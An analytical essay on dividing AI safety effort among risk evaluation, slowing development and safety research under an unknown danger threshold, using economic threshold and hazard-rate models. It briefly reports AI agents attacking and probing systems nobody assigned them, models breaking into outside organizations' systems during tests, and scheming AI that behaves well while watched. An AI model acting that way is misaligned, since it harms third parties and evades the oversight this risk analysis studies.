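# Early warning, slowing down and steerability: dividing safety effort when the hazard's location is unknown

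## Three ways to spend on safety when nobody knows where the danger begins

A society that develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how fast to go. More capable systems bring larger benefits in medicine, science and ordinary work. But there may also be a danger threshold, a level of capability beyond which catastrophe begins or becomes much more likely. Nobody knows where the threshold is, and some people doubt that it exists.

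Safety effort can go into foresight, brakes or steering. Foresight means finding out where the danger threshold lies or how high the present risk is, through tests of AI models, forecasts and monitoring. Brakes are the ability to slow, pause or stop development, and the use of that ability. Steering is research and safeguards that make a given level of capability safer. Skilled people, computing power and political attention are scarce, so more effort on one of the three usually leaves less for the others. The problem is how to divide effort among them and when to change that division. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly for environmental catastrophes.

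If everyone knew where the threshold was, the problem would be fairly easy. Developers could advance to just short of it and wait there until steering had moved it further out. If AI brought no benefits, nobody would need to advance at all. But waiting does harm too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might prevent many of these deaths.

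### Keeping the frontier inside the safe range

The three-part division comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). It is about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. In Carlsmith's view, how well a civilization copes with that danger depends mainly on three "security factors".

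| | Carlsmith's name for it | Carlsmith's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Risk evaluation: being able to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of AI development carries | Tests for dangerous abilities and motives, forecasts, structured arguments that a system is safe |
| Brakes | Capability restraint: being able to steer and restrain development when safety requires it | Caution by a single developer, limits on computing power, agreements that others can verify, government enforcement |
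| Steering | Safety progress: being able to develop new levels of capability safely | Work on an AI's motives, limits on what it could do if it went wrong, hardening the outside world against attack |

To show how the factors fit together, Carlsmith places all of AI capability on one line. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range runs up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Steering pushes the edge of the range outward, foresight estimates where the edge and the frontier are, and brakes hold the frontier back when it comes too close to the edge. Carlsmith's companion essay, *AI for AI safety*, describes two ways of succeeding. Outpacing means expanding the range fast enough that the frontier never reaches its edge, and restraining means holding the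 frontier back.

The danger threshold is the edge of that range, so it can move. Its position depends partly on facts of nature, such as which training methods produce AI systems with bad motives. Carlsmith calls the full set of these facts the "problem profile". The threshold also depends on what people have learned to do about them, and a little on convention, because safety comes in degrees and somebody has to choose what probability of failure still counts as safe.

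Carlsmith compares the problem to that of explorers crossing an unlit cave. Toxic slime coats some of the rock and gives off poison gas when anyone touches it. The explorers can melt it harmlessly with a heat lamp, but the slime is hard to see, and they have only a weak flashlight. The flashlight stands for foresight, the heat lamp for steering, and brakes for the ability to stand still until the slime ahead has melted.

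Each tool is much less useful without the others. Explorers who cannot stop gain little from a better flashlight beyond seeing what they are about to touch. Explorers who can stop but have no lamp stay alive where they are, but they never cross the cave unless the flashlight shows a way around. Explorers with a lamp but no flashlight waste effort because they have to melt everything in front of them, whether it is slime or bare rock. In practice, the tools overlap more than they do in the cave. Carlsmith notes that making a system safe and finding out whether it is safe are closely related tasks. Research into what happens inside a model can serve both, so counting it under only one in a budget will understate spending on the other.

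Carlsmith uses "steer" in a different sense from the one in the division into foresight, brakes and steering. The verb appears in Carlsmith's definition of capability restraint, and a later essay on restraint adds that restraint can mean "actively steering" as well as showing a red or green light. Steering there means directing development toward less dangerous kinds of system, for instance narrow tools in place of autonomous agents. In the three-way division, a rule that forbids autonomous agents and permits narrow tools belongs to the brakes, because steering covers only what makes a system of given capability safer. The same essay separates "building the brakes", which gives a society the option to restrain development, from the decision to use them. Building brakes takes diplomacy, law and engineering, while using them also delays whatever good the technology would have done.

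### Beliefs and bets

Someone who does not know where the threshold lies can still assign probabilities to where it might be. A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the probability after taking that evidence into account. Suppose a developer's prior that its next model lies beyond the threshold is 20 percent, and it has a test that raises an alarm for 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and the alarm would sound for 16 of them. It would also sound for 8 of the 80 safe ones. The posterior after an alarm is therefore 16 in 24, or 67 percent. After silence it is 4 in 76, or about 5 percent, so neither result settles whether the model is dangerous.

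Decision theorists turn beliefs into a choice by calculating expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Suppose a safe release is worth 10 units and a catastrophe is worth −100. On the prior alone, releasing the model has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, and holding it back has a value of zero, so the developer should hold it back. After a silent test, the expected value of releasing rises to about +4, so the developer should release. The test is valuable because it changes the decision. A developer under so much pressure that it will release whatever the result gains nothing from testing.

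The answer depends heavily on the assumptions behind the calculation. Bostrom starts with a very simple choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch raised that to 1,400 years, by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone stayed below about 97 percent. This counts only people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations for separate work, but Carlsmith thinks any overall judgment has to include them, and a risk of extinction matters far more once they count. The simple choice also leaves out waiting while the technology becomes safer, an option that Bostrom adds later and that slowing down and steerability both depend on.

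Priors differ just as widely. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in a worked example of AI development at full speed. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures refer to different events and periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but they still show clear disagreement.

### Hazard per month and hazard per step

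Slowing down changes when the danger occurs, which a single probability of catastrophe doesn't show. Models of the problem therefore use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazard rates add up over time to the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan gives the example of a hazard rate that stays at 0.01 a month. Over twelve months, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the earlier months have passed without catastrophe.

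Halving the hazard nearly halves the probability of catastrophe when risk is low, but reduces it by a smaller proportion when risk is high. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and safety research that halved the hazard throughout would lower the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5. A hazard rate also differs from a probability because it can exceed one. In Gan's main scenario it reaches 1.20 a month at the end of full-speed development, and a full month at that rate would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

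Danger can build up in two ways. State hazard grows with each month spent at a given level of capability, because a system already in use has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. Step hazard grows with each advance in capability, however fast or slow, because every new model has properties that nobody has yet seen. The distinction seems to originate with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk*. The entry illustrates state hazard with asteroids: one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could.

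When both rates are constant, the arithmetic is short:

H = (state hazard per month × months) + (step hazard per unit of capability × units gained)

Gan's version lets both rates vary with capability and replaces the products with integrals, but it leads to the same conclusion. As an illustration, suppose an advance of one unit of capability carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.5 in total. If the advance takes 18 months, H is 0.18 + 0.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it takes 36 months, H is 0.36 + 0.5 and the probability is 58 percent, so slowing down by itself increases the risk. If safety research during the slower advance halves both rates, the probability falls to 35 percent. Similarly, state hazard continues to accrue during a pause while step hazard does not, but the postponed steps still have to be taken afterwards.

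The case for slowing down depends partly on which kind of hazard AI poses. The EA Forum's entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, in which case slowing down would add almost no danger. Gan assumes for the scenario that the hazard is half state and half step. A danger threshold could be either type. If crossing it sets off the catastrophe at once, it is a step hazard concentrated at a single unknown point. If crossing it instead makes each following month more dangerous, it raises the state hazard, and a developer who notices in time can still retreat.

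### How far ahead, and what kind of failure

Capability has many dimensions, as Carlsmith acknowledges, so developers need to avoid a set of unsafe regions rather than a single threshold at an unknown distance. A system might be poor at biology and very good at breaking into computers. The failure could also take several forms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists risks including loss of control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Even within loss of control, it remains an open question which training methods lead to scheming, where an AI behaves well under observation in order to pursue other aims later.

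Not knowing what kind of failure to expect hampers foresight and steering more than not knowing how far away it is. A test for skill at making pathogens may show quite accurately how close that danger is and still give no information about scheming. Safety research has the same weakness, since a method that works well under one problem profile may do little under another, and researchers can spend years reducing a hazard that was never the main one. Brakes depend less on a correct diagnosis. A halt to capability growth stops the steps toward every kind of failure at once, although it leaves the state hazard of existing systems in place. The usefulness of a narrower brake, such as a limit on using AI to do AI research, depends on how well its designers guessed the source of the danger.

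Formal models are tractable mostly because they fix the kind of danger in advance. Gan, for example, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and places capability on a scale from 0 to 1. Results from such a model bear on how far away the danger is, but they don't help us decide how many different dangers to test for.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. But by the summer of 2026, Amodei argues, AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In July, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to control the speed of progress. In August, Heath (2026)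 reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. By late September, OpenAI had halted development for the second time in three months and expected to do so again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

Support for slower progress does not settle how to divide the effort. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. Even people who want to slow down disagree about how much. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier,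 Part 2* (2026) he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, and wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible.

Much of that disagreement is about how much hazard a month of safety research removes, which, as Gan observes, nobody has measured. A useful answer would therefore be a rule rather than a fixed ratio of early warning to slowing down. Given a set of beliefs about the threshold, the hazards, the yield of safety research and the time before a rival catches up, the rule would identify where the next unit of effort does the most good and which observations should shift effort elsewhere. It would also have to account for rivals, such as the two racing countries in one of Carlsmith's examples, though a single decision-maker is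 enough to state the problem.

We still have to decide which possible worlds the rule should serve. Carlsmith calculates the overall chance of success by multiplying the probability of each problem profile by the chance of coping with it, then adding the results. Maximizing that sum is different from demanding safety in the worst case, and Carlsmith warns that a demand for provable safety could take resources from cheaper measures that would work in likelier worlds. But Carlsmith is also disturbed by how many approaches amount to accepting death if the problem turns out to be hard. To deserve a share of the budget, a very hard profile doesn't have to be likely, but it does need a fair probability and some form of spending that would still make a difference if it turned out to be real.

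## Moving toward a danger threshold that gives no warning

The simplest version of the problem has one decision-maker, one danger threshold and no warning. The decision-maker can raise the level of capability or leave it where it is. Crossing the threshold brings a catastrophe that is final and visible at once (harm that takes years to appear needs a different analysis). Neither testing nor waiting reveals where the threshold lies, so the decision-maker can find out whether a higher level is safe only by moving to it.

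Economists developed this model for natural resources. Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, consider an underground store of fresh water near a coast. Heavy pumping lowers the water, and if it falls below some unknown level, seawater enters and ruins the supply. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, uses the same example, mainly to study several users who share one reservoir, but solves the case of a single owner first. In 1976 Kemp studied a similar problem, how fast to use up a stock of unknown size, and Kumar (2005) returned to it in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*. A cake shrinks with every bite, but rain refills an aquifer, so a rate of pumping that has done no harm so far can continue for ever. In this model, the same is true of a level of AI capability.

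### What surviving an advance teaches

Diekert calls the learning in this model "affirmative". An advance that doesn't cross the threshold confirms that the new level is safe, but not how close the threshold now is. Diekert gives the example of inflating a balloon. Most people know roughly the sizes at which balloons burst, but nobody can tell when a particular balloon will, and the fact that it hasn't burst yet doesn't help much.

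In terms of probabilities, survival cuts off the part of the prior that the developer has already passed and scales up the rest. Let F(x) be the prior probability that the threshold lies at or below level x. If level s is safe, the chance of surviving an advance from s to x is

[1 − F(x)] / [1 − F(s)]

Suppose capability runs from 0 to 1, the developer knows that level 0.2 is safe, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1. The chance of surviving a move from 0.2 to x is then (1 − x)/0.8. If the developer moves to 0.5 and survives, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. An advance of 0.1 carries a 12.5 percent risk from 0.2, a 20 percent risk from 0.5 and a 50 percent risk from 0.8, because the threshold must lie in the remaining range, which shrinks with each safe advance. With this prior, each safe advance makes the next one of the same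 size riskier.

*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) applies the same rule in a model of the world economy and climate. The threshold is a temperature, and in the main case it is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest warming so far and 4.27°C. The risk of crossing it with another half a degree of warming is about 14 percent starting from the 2005 level and about 28 percent starting from 2.5°C.

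Under an exponential prior, the risk per unit of advance is the same everywhere, so surviving one advance does not change the danger of the next. Diekert assumes that this risk never falls as the safe range grows, which allows both exponential and uniform priors. The assumption rules out a developer who believes that the danger is concentrated in one narrow stretch and who would relax after passing it.

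### One step or none

The best level also depends on the payoff from each level. Suppose that the developer receives a payoff of x in every period at level x, and zero in every period after a catastrophe. If the developer has no preference for earlier payoffs, the expected payoff per period from moving to x and staying there is x(1 − x)/0.8.

| Level chosen | Chance of surviving the move | Expected payoff per period |
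|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (stay) | 100% | 0.200 |
| 0.35 | 81.25% | 0.284 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.3125 |
| 0.65 | 43.75% | 0.284 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The best choice is 0.5. At any level x, going slightly further adds a little to the payoff but puts all of x at risk. The risk per unit of advance is 1/(1 − x), so the expected loss per unit is x/(1 − x), which exceeds the gain of 1 once x passes 0.5. Stopping at 0.5 carries a 37.5 percent chance of catastrophe but raises the expected payoff by 56 percent.

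A more careful developer might want to go to 0.35 first, see whether anything happens, and only then continue. The chance of surviving the first half is 0.65/0.8, or 81.25 percent, and the chance of surviving the second is 0.5/0.65, or about 77 percent. Their product is 62.5 percent, the same as the chance of surviving the move in one go. The stop at 0.35 achieves nothing because the developer learns nothing there that would change the plan. It also slightly lowers the expected payoff in that period, from 0.3125 to 0.284.

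Once the developer has survived at 0.5, it should stop. Staying yields 0.5 for certain, while moving to 0.6 has an 80 percent chance of yielding 0.6, for an expected value of 0.48. The developer therefore never learns where the threshold is. Tsur and Zemel reach the same conclusion for the aquifer. If the threshold lies beyond the planned stopping point, the planner never finds out that the plan was safe. Tsur and Zemel also show that the planner can write the whole plan at the start, because nothing that happens before a catastrophe gives a reason to revise it.

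Diekert proves, for a wide range of payoffs and priors, that the best policy is either to experiment once, at the start, or never to experiment. If staying put is best today, it is best tomorrow too, because the decision-maker will face the same choice with the same information. If moving is best, splitting the move into steps makes it no safer, because the chances of surviving each step multiply to the chance of surviving the whole distance. A preference for earlier payoffs also favours arriving sooner. In Diekert's version, the owner enjoys the first period's extra water before any collapse, so splitting the move postpones part of the risk by a period. But Diekert shows that this advantage never makes up for the period spent at the lower level, provided the second step is worth taking at all.

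Slowing down therefore does not reduce the risk by itself. A developer that advances from 0.2 to 0.5 at 0.02 a month takes 15 months, and at half that speed it takes 30. The slower developer faces half the hazard rate at each level, but for twice as long. The cumulative hazard is 0.47 in both cases, which gives a 37.5 percent probability of catastrophe. An unknown threshold is a pure step hazard, so a slower advance helps only if the developer uses the extra months for work such as safety research or tests.

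Being able to stop matters because a developer that has started moving and cannot stop at 0.5 will go on to 1, where catastrophe is certain. In this model, nearly all the value of brakes comes from stopping at the right place, and approaching that place gradually adds no value.

### Why valuable safe ground discourages experiments

The size of the best step depends on the level the developer already knows to be safe. The best step is 0.3 from a safe level of 0.2, 0.1 from 0.4, and zero from 0.5 or more. Diekert proves that the best step generally shrinks as the safe level rises ("the more the decision maker knows, the less she wants to learn"), because the developer has more to lose and less to gain.

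A developer that took a reckless gamble and survived at 0.7 should therefore stay at 0.7. Going back to 0.5 would give up some of the payoff without making anything safer, since 0.7 has also proved safe. Tsur and Zemel find the same pattern in the aquifer, where the best policy across a range of water levels is to leave the level alone. Pumping more would risk the disaster, and letting the water rise would give up water without adding any protection. They had earlier found such a range in a model of species threatened with extinction. Where a society ends up then depends on where it started, even if everybody holds the same beliefs.

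Capability levels known to be safe can also become more valuable without any further advance. Suppose people learn to make better use of existing AI systems, and every level of capability yields 0.2 more than before. The best level to move to falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the chance of surviving the move rises to 75 percent. If every level yields 0.6 more, the best policy is to stay at 0.2.

Counting catastrophe as a loss has the same effect, because only the gap between surviving and not surviving matters. The running example scores catastrophe at zero, which is lenient. With a loss of 0.6 per period, three times the safe level's payoff, the developer should not move at all. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would probably set the loss much higher.

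Doubt about whether the threshold exists has the opposite effect. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that no threshold lies below 1, and otherwise keeps the uniform prior, the best destination rises to 0.9 when catastrophe scores zero. The developer has a 56 percent chance of surviving that much longer move. But a loss of 1.4 from catastrophe would be enough to keep even this developer at 0.2. Whether to experiment therefore depends on the value of what would be lost and the probability that no threshold lies below 1, and survival so far provides little information about either.

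If the developer knew where the threshold was, the severity of the catastrophe would hardly matter. Tsur and Zemel show that a planner who knows the critical water level never crosses it, so the best policy is the same whether the damage would be permanent or expensive to repair. Severity affects the best policy only when the planner might cross that level by mistake.

### When smaller steps are better

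The once-or-never result depends on the catastrophe being equally bad however far the developer overshoots. If a small overshoot does less damage than a large one, splitting the move can be worthwhile. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 in one step gives an expected overshoot of 0.056, counting cases without a crossing as zero. Two equal steps halve that figure, and ten equal steps reduce it to a tenth. Smaller steps therefore limit the damage, but the probability of crossing stays at 37.5 percent however many steps the developer takes.

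A market of unknown size provides an economic example. Rob's 1988 working paper *Learning and Capacity Expansion in a New Market under Uncertainty*, which became *Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty* (1991), describes firms that build plants in successive waves. Each plant earns a price of 1 per period as long as capacity is below demand. Once capacity exceeds demand, the price falls to zero, and everyone can see that the market is full. Firms cannot recover the money spent on surplus plants, so the waste grows with the overshoot.

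Rob shows that firms then expand gradually. With a uniform prior, each wave of building fills a constant fraction of the remaining range. If next period's money is worth 90 percent of this period's, that fraction is 29 percent when a plant costs two periods' revenue and 9 percent when it costs five. Small steps are profitable here because firms that discover the market is full save the cost of the next wave. Competing firms even expand too slowly from society's point of view, since they ignore what later firms learn from their entry.

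In the climate model of *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the harm from overshooting a threshold depends on the stock of carbon dioxide. One of the model's thresholds makes the climate more sensitive to greenhouse gases. If the world crosses it while the stock is low, sharp cuts in emissions can limit the extra warming, but if the stock is high, the same cuts come too late. In the most severe version of this threshold, the best policy lowers peak warming from 3.3 to 2.8°C if the world happens never to cross it. The possibility of tipping points also raises the best carbon tax, by an amount that grows over time.

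Even when damage depends on the overshoot, gradual movement is best only if the value of what remains falls steeply enough as the overshoot grows. Diekert points out that a catastrophe that leaves something behind is also less frightening, which encourages a larger experiment. For AI, small increases in capability would offer real protection if people could still contain a system that was only just past the threshold, but not if crossing it means extinction or a permanent loss of control.

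Limits on speed also produce a series of steps, simply because a developer that wants to go from 0.2 to 0.5 but can add only 0.1 at a time needs three steps. Diekert shows that such a limit can also lower the level at which it is best to stop. In one of the paper's cases, the payoff is the square root of the level, the prior is uniform up to 1, and each period counts for 80 percent of the one before. An owner who starts at 0.2 should jump to 0.4. If steps cannot exceed 0.1, the owner should go to 0.3 and then stop at about 0.39, because the same small advance is riskier from the higher starting point and its immediate reward is no larger.

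Slow brakes create a related difficulty. In a version of Lemoine and Traeger's model without delays in warming, the best policy is to hold the temperature, for most of a century, at the highest level that has turned out to be safe. In their full model, the climate responds to emissions with a lag, and holding the temperature exactly at that level is no longer worthwhile. Similarly, if development continues for another 0.1 after the decision to stop, the developer has to brake at 0.4 to stop at 0.5.

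When damage is reversible, a developer can also learn from crossing the threshold. If it was safe at 0.2, crosses the threshold by moving to 0.6, and recovers, it knows that the threshold lies between the two and can lower the upper limit of its search. Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, study pollution that does damage above an unknown level and that a manager can clean up at a cost. Their computations suggest that the best series of experiments can cross the same threshold several times. This is hard to reconcile with Diekert's summary of the paper, in which the manager revises the upper limit only once. In either case, the manager gets useful information from crossing the threshold, which requires that someone survive to use it.

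### If standing still is dangerous too

Many economists model the danger with a hazard rate instead of a fixed threshold, which makes it a state hazard. If the rate stays at h per year, the average wait for the catastrophe is 1/h years. Diekert objects that in such models the catastrophe eventually happens with probability 1, even if people stop all further exploitation. With a fixed threshold that nobody has crossed yet, people can avoid the catastrophe forever by going no further.

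The two descriptions correspond to different kinds of uncertainty. *The Economics of Tipping Points*, a review of the field by Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), distinguishes a threshold that is fixed but unknown from one that is itself random. When the threshold is random, a water level that was harmless last year can be disastrous this year because outside conditions have changed. Tsur and Zemel give the example of pollution spreading from a source near the aquifer. They find that the broad range of levels at which it was safe to settle then disappears, because no level is permanently safe.

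A second version of the running example shows how much this choice matters. In it, the hazard rate at level x is 0.08x² a year, and the developer discounts future payoffs at 2 percent a year. A constant hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate, because both make distant payoffs count for less. The value of holding x forever is therefore x/(0.02 + 0.08x²), which is highest at x = 0.5, the same level as before.

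But the two models differ at 0.5. In the threshold model, the developer takes a single 37.5 percent risk, and if it survives, the danger is over. In the hazard-rate model, reaching 0.5 is harmless, but staying there carries a 2 percent risk every year. The total risk reaches 18 percent after ten years and 37.5 percent after about 23, and it continues to rise. Retreating to 0.2 does nothing for a developer that has survived the threshold, but in the hazard-rate model it would cut the yearly risk to about 0.3 percent. Safety research is valuable before the next advance in the threshold model, and for as long as the system keeps running in the hazard-rate model.

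The advice changes again if the hazard is the same at every level. With a fixed hazard of 2 percent a year, the value of holding x is x/0.04, and the best level is 1. Caution would not lower the risk, so the developer should take the benefits while they last. Li and colleagues compare this to an asteroid that people cannot stop, which would give them a reason to consume more before it hits. Tsur and Zemel prove the corresponding result for the aquifer, where a constant risk of irreversible loss makes it best to pump faster than if there were no risk.

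The meaning of a year without catastrophe also depends on the model. Li and colleagues describe work by Gerlagh and Liski in which the hazard is either zero or some fixed positive rate, and nobody knows which. Suppose the two are equally likely at first and the positive rate is 5 percent a year. After 20 years without a catastrophe, the probability that there is any danger has fallen from 50 to about 26 percent. This learning by waiting makes survival good news, the opposite of what a uniform prior on a threshold implies. The difference affects the best carbon tax, which can grow more slowly than the economy in Gerlagh and Liski's climate model but grows faster than the economy in Lemoine and Traeger's.

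AI probably poses both kinds of danger. A model that was harmless at release may become dangerous as more people use it, connect it to better tools or find new ways to misuse it. If so, the lack of harm so far is weaker evidence of safety. Diekert, following Lemoine and Traeger, suspects that randomness in these models of catastrophe often represents ignorance about the trigger. That would favour the threshold model as the more basic description, but it still wouldn't be safe to assume that a pause carries no risk.

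## When the harm arrives long after its cause

A developer may cross a danger threshold without noticing, because a scheming AI system, for instance, could behave well for years. Suppose nobody can observe the crossing, and the catastrophe follows after a random delay. If no catastrophe has happened yet, either the developer hasn't reached the threshold, or it has already crossed it and the harm hasn't happened yet.

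On a small scale, harm from AI has already gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, during tests of their hacking skills, broke into the real systems of three outside organizations. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when it searched its records. The two organizations it could reach had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

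A catastrophe could develop in the same way. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people can no longer reduce the risk by much. That point could come years before anyone deploys superhuman AI.

### What a developer learns by standing still

Suppose that the last advance triggered a catastrophe with probability p, and that a triggered catastrophe arrives at a constant rate of D a year. The chance that it has still not arrived after t years is e^(−Dt). There are then two ways to get through t years unharmed. Either the advance triggered nothing, which has probability 1 − p, or it triggered a catastrophe that is still to come, which has probability p e^(−Dt). For a developer that has survived so far, the probability that a catastrophe is on its way is therefore

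p e^(−Dt) / [1 − p + p e^(−Dt)]

With p = 0.2 and D = 0.5, which makes the average delay two years, the probability that a surviving developer has already triggered a catastrophe falls to about 8 percent after two years and 2 percent after five. Out of 100 such developers, 20 would have triggered a catastrophe. After two years it would have struck about 13 of them, leaving 87 survivors, including about 7 whose catastrophe is still to come.

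Waiting gives the developer information, but waiting alone doesn't reduce the risk from its last advance, which was 20 percent on the day the developer made it. Thirteen of the 100 have already suffered the harm, and another seven will. The pause does allow the survivors to make their next decision with more confidence.

When harm is immediate, waiting reveals nothing new about the hazard's location. In *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025), for example, the owner of a resource learns nothing more about the tipping point until reserves fall to a new low. When harm is delayed, waiting can provide this information, although, as Gan notes, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause.

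The longer the delay between cause and harm, the less a developer learns from each year of waiting. If D is 0.1, so that the average delay is ten years, the probability that a crossing has already happened is still 13 percent after five years without harm, and takes 25 years to fall to 2 percent. Searching old records can be much quicker. If a search would uncover 90 percent of crossings and finds none, it is as reassuring as 4.6 years of waiting when D is 0.5, or 23 years when D is 0.1. If it does find one, the developer may still have time to act. But Anthropic's first search missed an incident, so developers need a realistic estimate of how much their searches miss.

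The formula also assumes that the catastrophe is as likely to arrive in the first year as in any later one. If a catastrophe needs at least three years to develop, three years without one are no evidence of safety. The problem is worse if an AI system is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm, because a pause might deny it that opportunity and the developer could then mistake its waiting for good behaviour.

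### The legacy of past advances

Most developers have made many advances at different times. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, show how to combine their risks. They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier advances have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

The paper's illustration is a skater on thin ice. Skating further from the shore is more fun, but the ice gets thinner. The first crack is the trigger, but the ice still holds for a while, and the skater can turn back. When it breaks, the damage depends on how far away the shore is. In the model, the skater never hears the crack and has to judge from the route so far whether there has been one.

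Let m be the highest level of capability that the developer has tried, and F(m) the prior probability that the threshold lies at or below it. Let P be the probability, calculated from the same prior, of getting this far without a catastrophe. Then

legacy = 1 − [1 − F(m)] / P

The fraction is the probability that the threshold still lies ahead, given survival. With no delay, P equals 1 − F(m) and the legacy is zero. With a delay, P is larger because it includes the cases in which a catastrophe has been triggered but has not yet arrived.

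The running example shows why dates matter. Its prior is uniform between 0.2 and 1, the developer has now reached 0.5, and D is 0.5 a year.

| How the developer got from 0.2 to 0.5 | Legacy today |
|---|---|
| In one jump, five years ago | 5% |
| Half the distance five years ago, half today | 25% |
| In one jump, today | 37.5% |

All three developers have the same capability and ran the same total risk, but the first has had five years for trouble to appear and the last has had none. Speed made no difference to the risk when harm was immediate, but now it affects what a developer knows on reaching a given capability. At a steady pace, the legacy on reaching 0.5 is 31 percent if the move takes 15 months and 9 percent if it takes 12.5 years.

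Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, make the same point about pollution. Survival is good evidence that the tipping point still lies ahead if most of the pollution dates from long ago, but it is hardly evidence if pollution has risen sharply in the last few years. They add that a rule based only on the present level can still produce the best policy, provided the planner commits to following it from the start. After a deviation, the same level corresponds to different beliefs about the tipping point, so the rule gives the wrong policy. An AI developer that has rushed ahead of its plan therefore can't return to the plan's capability limits as if it had followed them all along.

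The legacy also connects the two kinds of model that economists have used for catastrophes. Liski and Salanié point out that models with an unknown threshold and immediate harm set the legacy to zero, since everyone knows that the threshold still lies ahead. Models with a hazard rate in effect set it to one, because the catastrophe is bound to come. When the catastrophe is delayed, the legacy lies between zero and one and falls toward zero with each year that passes without a catastrophe.

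### When a larger legacy calls for boldness

The best policy depends on the order of two levels. QE is the level at which the planner should stop if it knows that no past advance has triggered anything. QD is the level it should aim for if it knows that a catastrophe is on its way. At each of them, the gain from a small further advance exactly equals its expected cost:

At QE: gain = D/(D + r) × k × L

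At QD: gain = D/(D + r) × L′

Here L is the loss if the catastrophe happens at that level, k is the risk of crossing the threshold per unit of advance, L′ is how much a small advance adds to the loss, and r is the discount rate. The fraction D/(D + r) is less than one because the harm comes later. The planner worries about starting a catastrophe at QE and about making one worse at QD.

Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers the case where QE is below QD and the planner starts below both. Lowering the level would then do little to limit the damage. The best policy never lowers the level, and it stops raising it somewhere between QE and QD. At the stopping point, the cost of going further is an average of the two costs above, weighted by the legacy, so the stopping point is higher when the legacy is larger. A planner who thinks the harm has probably already been triggered has less left to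 protect, and may as well take the benefits available before it arrives.

In one simulation, too many infections during a pandemic could cause the health system to collapse. The planner gives economic activity a lot of weight relative to deaths. Infections start at 32 in the model's units, and the stopping level ranges from 50 with no legacy to 110 when collapse is certain. The planner lets infections grow so fast that the legacy rises along the way.

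The effect can be much smaller. Suppose that in the running example a catastrophe ends all payoffs, future payoffs lose 2 percent of their value each year, and D is 0.5. The theorem's stopping condition then gives a best level of 0.51 with no legacy, 0.52 with a legacy of 37.5 percent, and 0.58 with a legacy of 90 percent.

In Liski and Salanié's example of a carbon budget of unknown size, a planner who can do little about the damage should stop emitting at some finite budget if the initial legacy is below a critical value. Above that value, the planner should emit as much as possible for ever, which is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

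### When it calls for retreat

The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which QD is below QE because the damage rises steeply with the level. Here a larger legacy makes the planner more cautious. It may retreat, wait while the legacy shrinks, and then advance again. It ends up at QE or, if it had already gone beyond QE, back at its highest past level. The theorem does not cover cases in which the best policy would certainly trigger the catastrophe.

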